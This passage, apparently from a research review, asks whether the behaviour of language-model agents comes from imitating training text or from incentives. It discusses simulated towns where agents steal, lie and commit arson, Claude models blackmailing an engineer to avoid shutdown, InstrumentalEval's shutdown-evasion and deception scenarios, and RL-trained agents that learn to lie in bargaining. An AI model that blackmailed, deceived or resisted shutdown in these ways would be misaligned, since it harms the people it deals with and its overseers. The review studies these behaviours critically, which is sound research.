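where s is the original score, and any result below zero counts as zero. Suppose one pair of networks scores 0.40 with τ at 0.35, and another scores 0.30 with τ at 0.05. The calibrated scores are 0.08 and 0.26, so the pair that looked less similar is the more similar one.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. Before calibration, a standard measure of overall similarity rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. A second measure, of whether two networks agree on which items are closest to one another, still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. More capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree on how the items are arranged overall. Several of the vision models had never trained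 on text, so some of this agreement must come from the world, or from what people choose to photograph and describe.

Scores for behaviour need the same kind of baseline. If two models each cooperate in 90% of games, they will make the same choice in 82% of games by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement in 85% of games is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for a baseline can even reverse a conclusion. In Tieman and Markou's study, a larger raw compression distance was weakly associated with more shared mistakes, but the association changed direction once they corrected for the distance measured on the same answers with their characters scrambled.

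Shuffling rules out coincidence as the reason two models agree, but it cannot show whether the agreement comes from shared training text or from the payoffs both models face. Measuring how often each model agrees in the same games with agents that were not trained on text helps separate these two explanations.

### The Emergence simulations as a common garden

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared language models by running five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town, so only the models differed.

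Agents could talk, publish, trade credits and vote on laws. They died if their energy ran out. They could also steal, punch one another and burn buildings, although the instructions described these acts as crimes. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account. The researchers checked suspected lies against records such as the credit ledger, and most confirmed lies were false claims of having no credits left.

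| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The Grok agents were all dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted up to a week but failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low total of two crimes is not good evidence of restraint. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, not counting 11 cases in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments. Neither the number of crimes nor the number of lies is a fair summary of a model's behaviour on its own.

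Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, but they published figures for only one representative run of each. They do not present the results as a ranking of models or as proof of what caused the differences. Single runs are enough to show that the same rules and payoffs could produce both a town without crime and one with hundreds of crimes, so the payoffs did not force agents to break the law. Without figures from the other runs, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 683 and 183 is chance. The exact counts are also uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes for the mixed town, not 352.

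Even if the differences are reliable, they could have come from any part of the models' training or from the set-up. The Grok model was a version without extended reasoning. Each prompt also told the agent which model powered it, so an agent might have acted out its model's public reputation, which would be a form of imitation. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, and one agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict". Researchers could run a better test by hiding the model's name from the agents, matching the reasoning settings and publishing every run.

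Comparing models in one environment is not enough, because a model can have a tendency that a peaceful town never brings out. A Claude agent called Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent twice burned down Kade's home, and Kade responded with a threat and two thefts.

Akkil and colleagues also found that crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one, and suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and individual agents varied widely. Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown, while the third committed three.

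### Choosing lineages and counting replicates

An experimenter should choose models that differ in the suspected cause and are otherwise as alike as possible. To test whether text about managed teams leads agents to appoint a manager, the most useful lineages are those that learned from very different amounts of such text but are equally good at the task. Models with public training data are especially valuable because researchers can search the text. Models trained only on old text can widen the contrast. A distilled family, such as Llama-3.2 or Ministral-3, should not count as a separate lineage if the study also includes its teacher or a close relative of its teacher.

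When lineages differ in too many ways to compare directly, the experimenter can compare pairs of models within each lineage, so that differences between lineages matter less. Suppose five unrelated lineages each include two similar models, only one of which had further training on workplace conversations. By chance alone, the model with further training would appoint a manager more often in all five pairs once in 32 times.

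For claims about language models in general, the unit of replication is the trained model, not the conversation. Further conversations with one model give a more precise estimate of that model's behaviour but reveal nothing about the next model. With M independent lineages, one model from each and R runs per model, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_L²/M + σ_R²/(MR))

where σ_L is the spread between lineages and σ_R the spread between runs of one model. Suppose the rate of central assignment varies between lineages by 20 percentage points, and single yes-or-no runs vary by 50. Three lineages with 100 runs each give a standard error of 11.9 points. Increasing this to 1,000 runs each lowers it only to 11.6, while 12 lineages with 100 runs each bring it down to 6.0.

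Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in 37 of them. They therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. For a study of only how one named model behaves, the right unit is the independent run. A simulated town counts as one run, however many agents live in it.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

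If lineages behave differently under the same payoffs, the payoffs alone do not determine the behaviour, but imitation is only one possible explanation. The game may have several stable outcomes, some models may not be capable enough to find the one with the highest payoff, or developers may have instilled different dispositions. Imitation is likely if, among equally capable models, the trait is more common in those whose training data discussed it more. Incentives are the better explanation if every capable model shows the trait and the models that don't show it also fail simpler versions of the task.

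Agreement between lineages means little if they were all trained on text about people doing the same thing. The exception is agreement on a useless detail, such as the stand-up meeting, which suggests a common source whichever lineages share it. Agreement on a useful trait favours incentives when the lineages had little text to learn it from. Suppose that, for models trained on almost no text about managers, imitation would produce central assignment in 10% of lineages and the payoffs alone would produce it in 50%. If three independent lineages all show it, the evidence favours incentives by a ratio of 5³, or 125. If all three had been fine-tuned on the same teacher model's conversations, they would count as roughly one observation, and the ratio would be about 5. Even that would be too high if the teacher had learned the habit from text about managers and the three lineages had picked it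 up from those conversations.

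## Removing or adding training text

In data ablation, an experimenter tests whether a trait came from one class of text by training matched models with and without that text and comparing their behaviour. Comparing existing model families can suggest the source of a trait but rarely establishes it, because the families differ in many ways at once.

### The steps of an ablation

Suppose an experimenter suspects that the programming agents in the earlier example copied central assignment from accounts of managed teams. The experiment has six steps:

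1. Define the class of text. It might cover any passage in which one person gives others tasks at work. The experimenter also has to decide whether a ship's captain or a football coach counts.
2. Filter the training text. A keyword list is cheap enough to run on hundreds of billions of tokens, while a trained classifier costs more but catches more paraphrases.
3. Train matched models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. Other text has to fill the gap, and one extra model should lose an equal amount of randomly chosen text.
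4. Verify the removal by reading a random sample of the remaining text and by asking the filtered model about the subject.
5. Compare how the models behave in the same task with the same payoffs.
6. Add the text back by training the filtered model further on what the filter removed, and see whether the behaviour returns.

In an invented example, central assignment appears in 60% of groups built on the ordinary model, 56% after the random removal and 25% after the targeted one. The targeted removal therefore lowers the rate by 31 points more than the random removal does. If the rate returns to 55% when the experimenter adds the text back, but stays near 25% after the same amount of further training on unrelated text, the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

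### Removing and adding text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these steps to text about AI. It tested whether models choose harmful actions partly because their training text describes AIs that do. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

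For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents with a two-stage blocklist. They removed any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any other document that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "manipulates". The list flagged 9.3% of the text in the first stage of training and 7.9% in the second, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They checked the list against 529 hand-labelled documents, aiming to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans behaving badly or in conflict with people. This approach removes too much rather than too little. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking but also mentioned war with another intelligent species.

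Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included research papers, news articles and science fiction. One model's set described AIs taking harmful actions, and the other's described AIs choosing well in the same situations.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, such as making a successor AI loyal to its developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after further training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

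| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus harmful AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This is good evidence that models imitate the AIs they read about. Guessing between two options would have given about 50%, so the filtered model was not guessing. It did almost as well as the unfiltered model on seven tests of general ability, averaging 0.48 against 0.49. But its answers were closer to chance on personality tests, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

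Adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than removing text. The addition shows that text can change these choices, but not how much the text already in the corpus contributed to them, which the removal does show.

The standard errors, mostly one or two points, come from varying the wording and order of the options. The team trained only one model per condition, so these errors don't measure how much two training runs would differ by chance. The main comparison also lacks a model trained with a random 9% of documents removed. Each full training run cost about $35,000, so five matched pairs would cost about $350,000.

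All the models then received the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effects survived, but the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instruction that opened the prompt. The model with added documents about harmful AIs now chose harmful actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, the finished models chose harmful actions 42–43% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. Anyone who tested only finished models could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the effect of these documents, depending on when they were added.

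More fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions left the rates roughly unchanged. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

All these rates come from answers to single questions. The models did not carry out the actions they chose or interact with other agents, and Tice and colleagues say that models of this size lack the abilities needed for realistic agent tasks.

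### A model trained on text from before 1931

Selecting text by date requires no keyword list. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its "modern twin" has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

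The pair is best suited to traits that people wrote about only after 1930. Game theory is the clearest case. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the field's founding book in 1944, the prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950, and tit for tat became famous in the 1980s. If talkie played tit for tat as often as its twin, the game-theory literature would not be necessary for that behaviour, although talkie could still have learned it from older advice to repay like with like. Comparing the two models could also show whether stories about AI lead agents to deceive or seize control. Most of these stories are recent, but Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots overthrow humanity, was available in English by 1923, so the comparison would be between a little such fiction and a great deal, rather than between none and some.

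The pair cannot show whether agents learned ordinary bargaining from people, because text from long before 1931 already shows people haggling, bluffing and splitting the difference. High prices are a poor trait to test for the same reason. Old newspapers and court decisions cover railway rate wars and cartel prosecutions, so both models could have learned to avoid price wars. Managers are just as well documented, which rules out central assignment too. The software industry's daily stand-up meeting would be a better trait to test, because it is a useless detail that appeared only recently.

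Some later text also got through the date filter. The talkie models can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Game theory dates from the same years, so before a test that involves it, an experimenter should check whether talkie can explain terms like "prisoner's dilemma".

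The two models also differ in the quality of their text and in skill. Software transcribed talkie's text from scanned pages, with many errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also scores below its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models are similar in basic language and number skills. Talkie may therefore fail to cooperate in a complicated game because it lacks the skill, which makes a failure harder to interpret than cooperation.

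Fine-tuning also brought modern influences into the conversational version of talkie. The first examples came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored talkie's answers during further training, and the last round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller talkie answered in the style of web listicles. A group of conversational talkie agents might therefore cooperate because of habits picked up from Claude. The conversational version may also be a poor player, since *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that it struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions.

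talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the twin only as a base model. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two base models, with the game written as a document for them to continue, such as a ledger of two merchants' past dealings. Models with other cut-off dates could show when a trait first appears. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with cut-offs from 1875 to 1913, but their sizes range from 340 million to about 7 billion weights, and those with later cut-offs are often larger.

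### Adding agent-written posts, documents and stories

Training a finished model on additional text costs far less than pretraining a new one, but any resulting change may come from the extra training itself rather than the text's content. To control for this, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and fine-tuned separate copies on the same number of Reddit posts as a human baseline.

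On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the original model chose the true answer 36.6% of the time. This fell to 18.7% after the heaviest training on Moltbook and to 21.4% after the same training on Reddit. The test has 817 questions, so the 2.7-point gap between them could easily be chance. Another model scored the answers for alignment, from 1 to 100. The original model scored 93. The Moltbook and Reddit versions both scored lowest at the middle of three training intensities, at 80 and 75 respectively, with wide margins of error.

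Training on social media posts of any kind is a more likely cause of the model's drop in truthfulness than agent-written text in particular. Without the Reddit models for comparison, the agent-written text would have seemed responsible. However, Brach and colleagues matched the number of posts but not their length or topic, and they tested only one base model. They also did not measure how the fine-tuned models behave with one another.

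*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to change what its models had learned about AI from text. In one fictional test, an agent with a goal discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and learns of the engineer's affair. Some Claude models blackmailed the engineer. Training models on both synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

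Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. But the effect of the new stories does not show that old stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might also override a habit learned from reward in training, or a calculation based on the goal in the prompt.

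The team rejected reward as a cause, partly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. That run used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so we can learn little from it about the effect of rewarding success at other work. Removing science fiction from the pretraining data would be a more direct test, and the filtered model of Tice and colleagues is the closest existing example.

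Added documents do not always change behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop the model from becoming more generally misaligned when it later learned to reward hack, but they did not.

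### Measuring groups of agents

No published experiment appears to have removed a class of text from training data and then measured how the resulting models interact, but researchers have added text and measured how the models behave in groups.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI chatbots. The sets had the same tasks and settings but different user motives. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial set and mostly wanted to exploit them in the antisocial set.

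The researchers then put five agents in charge of a lake containing 100 tons of fish. Each agent's task was to maximise its own long-term income. The fish remaining each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so the stock would recover fully if each agent took 10 tons a month.

| Group | Runs in which the fish lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
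| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

Even the prosocial groups did worse than the original model, so fine-tuning seems to have done some damage regardless of what the documents described. Only the difference between the prosocial and antisocial agents, which is large, can be attributed to the users' motives.

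The payoffs did not favour the antisocial agents' behaviour. In one published run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month, planned to catch 12 in each of the next two and caught 15 in the fourth, when the stock collapsed. That comes to about 69 tons, whereas catching 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120.

The documents may have led the agents to copy exploitative people, or to expect exploitation from others. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake does best by taking the fish first, so it would be responding to incentives, but on the basis of a false belief. This expectation could explain the behaviour of the homogeneous groups. It is a less convincing explanation for the mixed groups, where the antisocial agent had already seen the others take 10 tons each and still usually exceeded the limits it had agreed to. In every mixed run, it also privately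 planned in the first month to mislead the others, much as the users in its training documents did.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about harmful AIs. When one agent using this model was grouped with four original agents, the fish lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, and the agent hardly ever planned to deceive. The antisocial agents' behaviour therefore depended on what their documents said about people, rather than resulting from reading about wrongdoing in general.

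Text can also affect agents that never trained on it. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, fine-tuned a Qwen3-14B agent on arguments for cooperation written by another model, Kimi-K2. They placed it in a team with four unmodified agents, and the team voted on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the fine-tuned agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%, so most of the increase came from its arguments. An experimenter who wants to know how a group behaves without a class of text therefore has to remove it from every agent's training, since one unfiltered agent could persuade the others to adopt the behaviour.

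### What filters miss and what they damage

The most careful work on incomplete removal comes from research on grammar, where it is easier to tell exactly what a sentence contains. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing every sentence with a particular construction from the training text, then testing whether models trained on the rest could still handle that construction. They usually could, because they had generalised from indirect evidence in other sentences.

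*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traced which of the sentences left after filtering had most influenced the models. Some contained constructions related to the one the filter was meant to remove, and others contained that construction itself. For example, a filter for agreement between words like "those" and plural nouns missed "those products" because "products" was not on its list. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports a manual check that found relevant evidence remaining in six of 1,000 sentences sampled at random from a filtered corpus.

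Behaviour is harder to filter than grammar, since an account of a managed team may not contain the word "manager". Even a filter that misses only one relevant document in a hundred can leave a lot of text. If 1% of a 500-billion-token corpus describes managed teams, about 50 million tokens would remain, more than three times as many as the set of stories that changed Claude's behaviour contained. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because Tice and colleagues found that text added late in training affected base models more than text spread throughout training.

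Filters can also remove skills along with the behaviour. A filter for price wars would delete much of what a model could read about demand and competition. The filtered model might then set low prices because it had become a poor seller, which would look like evidence that the ordinary model had been imitating people. It would help to test whether the filtered model can still find the monopoly price when it has no rival, a check Fish and colleagues used on their pricing agents. If it can, it has kept the basic skill.

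Another difficulty is that researchers usually run ablations on small models to save money, then apply the results to large ones. A small model may need to read about a behaviour that a larger one could work out for itself. Levine and colleagues gave a series of models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs as examples and asked them to write new ones. Larger models succeeded slightly more often, although their training text predated programming languages. The correct programs were very simple, such as one that reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. An experimenter should therefore repeat an ablation at several sizes and, if the effect shrinks as the models grow, should not assume that it holds for the largest.

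### When the behaviour survives

A behaviour that survives the removal of training text is not necessarily incentive-driven. In Alignment Pretraining, the filtered model still chose the harmful action on 31% of the article questions. Many of those actions, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would help with almost any goal, so convergence is a plausible explanation. However, the filter removed writing about AI but left writing about people, including many employees who cling to their jobs, hide mistakes and undermine their replacements, and the model may have been copying them. The experiment also never varied what the model stood to gain, so it provides no direct evidence about incentives.

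Later training on conversations written by other models is another possible source, as with Claude's influence on talkie. Testing the base model as well as the finished one helps detect this.

Incentives are the better explanation only if the earlier tests, with changed payoffs and with agents trained without text, also support that explanation. If agents trained on the filtered text keep appointing a manager even when doing so lowers their payoff, something else in their training is responsible.

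The experimenter can also widen the filter in stages. In an invented example, removing text about office managers lowers the share of groups with central assignment from 60% to 55%, and also removing text about armies, ships and sports teams lowers it to 20%. The agents could have learned the same arrangement from many kinds of writing, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that text hardly mattered. Each wider filter also removes more of the general knowledge in the training text, so the experimenter has to repeat the skill checks at every stage.

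## Tracking a behaviour through the stages of training

Removing text from pretraining does not show what reinforcement learning adds later, and Tice and colleagues left that stage out of their experiment. An experimenter can study the effect of reinforcement learning by giving the same test to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. If the model shows a trait before reinforcement learning begins, the trait came from text or examples. If the trait appears or grows under a reward that favours it, incentives probably played a part.

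| Pattern during reinforcement learning | What it supports | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Present before, and stable | Imitation of text or examples | The examples may come from a model that learned the trait through reward |
| Present before, and amplified | Text or examples supplied the trait and reward made it more common | Training with any reward might amplify it |
| New | Incentives, if the reward favours the trait | The trait may have been too rare to detect earlier |
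| Suppressed | Text or examples supplied the trait and later training worked against it | The model may only have stopped showing it in this test |

Traits that seem new need the most care. If a model shows a trait once in 1,000 answers, a test with 76 answers will miss it 93% of the time. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence from Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to produce patterns it could already produce. The experimenter should therefore sample the earlier checkpoint thousands of times before calling a trait new.

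A trait can also grow without the reward favouring it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, began to switch between English and Chinese in its reasoning. The model was rewarded mainly for correct answers, so the switching may have been a side effect.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had memorised much of the test. An experimenter who sees a trait grow therefore needs a control run with random rewards. The control should start from the same checkpoint, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that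 two OLMo 2 checkpoints changed differently when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards.

### Instrumental convergence and InstrumentalEval

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful. An agent cannot cure a disease or win at chess once it is switched off, so either goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the argument and applied it to acquiring resources as well as to survival. Instrumental convergence is an extreme case of incentive-driven convergence, in which almost any payoff would favour the behaviour.

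Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a step can be useful for many goals even if few agents would take it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An experiment therefore has to measure whether agents actually seek power, not just whether power would be useful to them. If they do seek it, imitation of science fiction about rebellious machines is a serious alternative to incentives as the explanation.

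InstrumentalEval tests for such behaviour with 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one, the model manages a three-person project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to report to a boss who may replace it. In another, the model has to say how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not notice. The second prompt comes close to asking for a covert plan, so a model may score highly by doing what it was told.

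Yufei He and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They compared finished models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Such models also differ in size, training text and developer, so a difference in their scores is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran the benchmark on Qwen3 models, including two that had only been pretrained. Each prompt ended with a short passage that either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. The pretrained models proposed or endorsed such strategies in 60% and 66% of valid cases with the encouragement, and in 25% and 24% with the prohibition. Pretraining on text alone can therefore produce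 these answers. Every prompt included one of the two passages, so the models' rates without them are unknown.

Later training made the models much more responsive to the passage. The larger model's instruction-tuned version gave convergent answers in 81.7% of cases with the encouragement and 2.8% with the prohibition. Researchers who use a single prompt could mistake this increased responsiveness for a change in the underlying tendency.

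### The OLMo-3 checkpoints

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on InstrumentalEval. The model's developers fine-tuned it on examples, then trained it to prefer the better of two answers, then applied reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as convergent. The table shows nine of the checkpoints.

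| Checkpoint | Convergent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

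Alparslan and colleagues conclude that convergent answers became more common early in reinforcement learning and less common later. The evidence for the decline is stronger. The fine-tuned and final models received different labels on 16 scenarios, and in 13 of those the behaviour had disappeared in the final model. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

The peak at step 200 may be noise. It is the highest of 14 measurements taken during reinforcement learning, and the rates at steps 175 and 275 are close to the rate before reinforcement learning began. Most of the rise happened earlier, during preference training, when 18 scenarios gained the behaviour and eight lost it. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time. Reinforcement learning may have had little effect at first and then reduced the behaviour.

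The researchers also checked whether the scenarios' wording explained the pattern. They labelled each scenario by whether it used harmful language, served a social good or presented people as obstacles. The labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing a statistical pattern associated with harmful wording left the difference between the fine-tuned and final models unchanged. Every checkpoint answered the same 76 scenarios, so wording could explain a difference between checkpoints only if the model's sensitivity to it had changed.

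Agreement between judges is a bigger problem. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same label to 68.75% of answers on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% for the final model. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement rate is exactly 100% minus GPT-4o's rate of convergent answers, and at the other six it is within three answers of that figure. The average gap between the two judges' scores is also nearly identical to GPT-4o's average score. Both patterns would follow if Gemini had scored almost every answer near zero. In that case, the whole trajectory depends on GPT-4o, and agreement rose at the end only because GPT-4o labelled fewer answers convergent.

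The limit on answer length could also have affected the trend. The study cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, whereas the developers allowed up to 32,768 in their own tests (*Olmo 3*, 2025). If later checkpoints reasoned for longer before settling on a plan, fewer plans would have reached the judge, and the rate would have fallen without any change in what the model would eventually propose.

Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about whether incentives can produce power-seeking. *Olmo 3* describes rewards for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, assigned either by programs that checked the answer or by a language model judge. None of these tasks rewarded a model for avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, so the incentive explanation does not predict a rise. The decline is evidence only against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning towards any goal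 will make a model seek power.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a penalty keeping the model close to an earlier version may have contributed to the pattern. That seems unlikely for the reinforcement-learning stage, which had no such penalty according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

The origin of the initial 25% is also uncertain. The fine-tuning examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, which had been through reinforcement learning. The preference training favoured answers from a large Qwen3 model over those from a very small one. OLMo-3 could therefore have copied habits that these models had acquired through reward. Testing the purely pretrained model, which the developers have released, would help. *Represented but misread* (2026) used that model to follow a different change through the same stages.

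A preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version found a similar decline, from 35.5% after fine-tuning (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% in the final model (13.2–32.9%). The behaviour disappeared in 17 scenarios and appeared in seven; a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers tested no checkpoints in between, so the test does not show whether the larger model also had an early rise.

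### Training agents together

InstrumentalEval tests one model at a time on written scenarios. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied groups and found that reasoning models tend to cooperate less in public goods games, but it also compared different models that had already been trained. Training agents together and tracking their behaviour as the weights change gives stronger evidence.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, followed models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families through training on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They removed the game's name and called the two choices A and B. All the models began with average rewards above the level for mutual defection, then drifted down to it as each agent learned to maximise its own reward. In earlier studies, small networks that were not trained on human text had also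 learned to defect. Together, these results are good evidence that the reward produces the defection, since it overcame whatever cooperative tendencies the language models started with.

Another of their games tests communication. Two agents divide some coins. Each is privately dealt a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends a message, then both propose how many coins to take. The pair earns most if both tell the truth and the agent with the winning hand takes the coins.

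Piche and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model under two rewards, with eight random seeds each. Agents rewarded for their own earnings claimed every coin and averaged 27.5 per round. Agents rewarded for the pair's total averaged 49.9, close to the maximum. Both groups started from the same weights, so differences in training text cannot explain the gap.

The selfish agents were honest about their hands, probably because they had nothing to gain by lying to an opponent that would claim all the coins anyway. Deception appeared when a Qwen agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily. The Qwen agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and its opponent accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The Qwen agent was rewarded only for coins, so the lying seems to have spread because it worked on this opponent.

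The learning rule mattered as well as the payoffs. Piche and colleagues also used Advantage Alignment, a method that adjusts each agent's learning according to how the other agent is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, most agents trained this way cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, although two of eight runs still produced greedy agents. All three runs with an OLMo-3 model in the coin game broke down after about 400 steps, so the successful runs only show what the method can do with one model family.

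Training can amplify dishonesty in bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its share of the gains from a sale, with no reward for lying. GPT-5.2 rated its honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Honesty fell by 0.35 when the model trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the learning rule, and the agents closed fewer deals.

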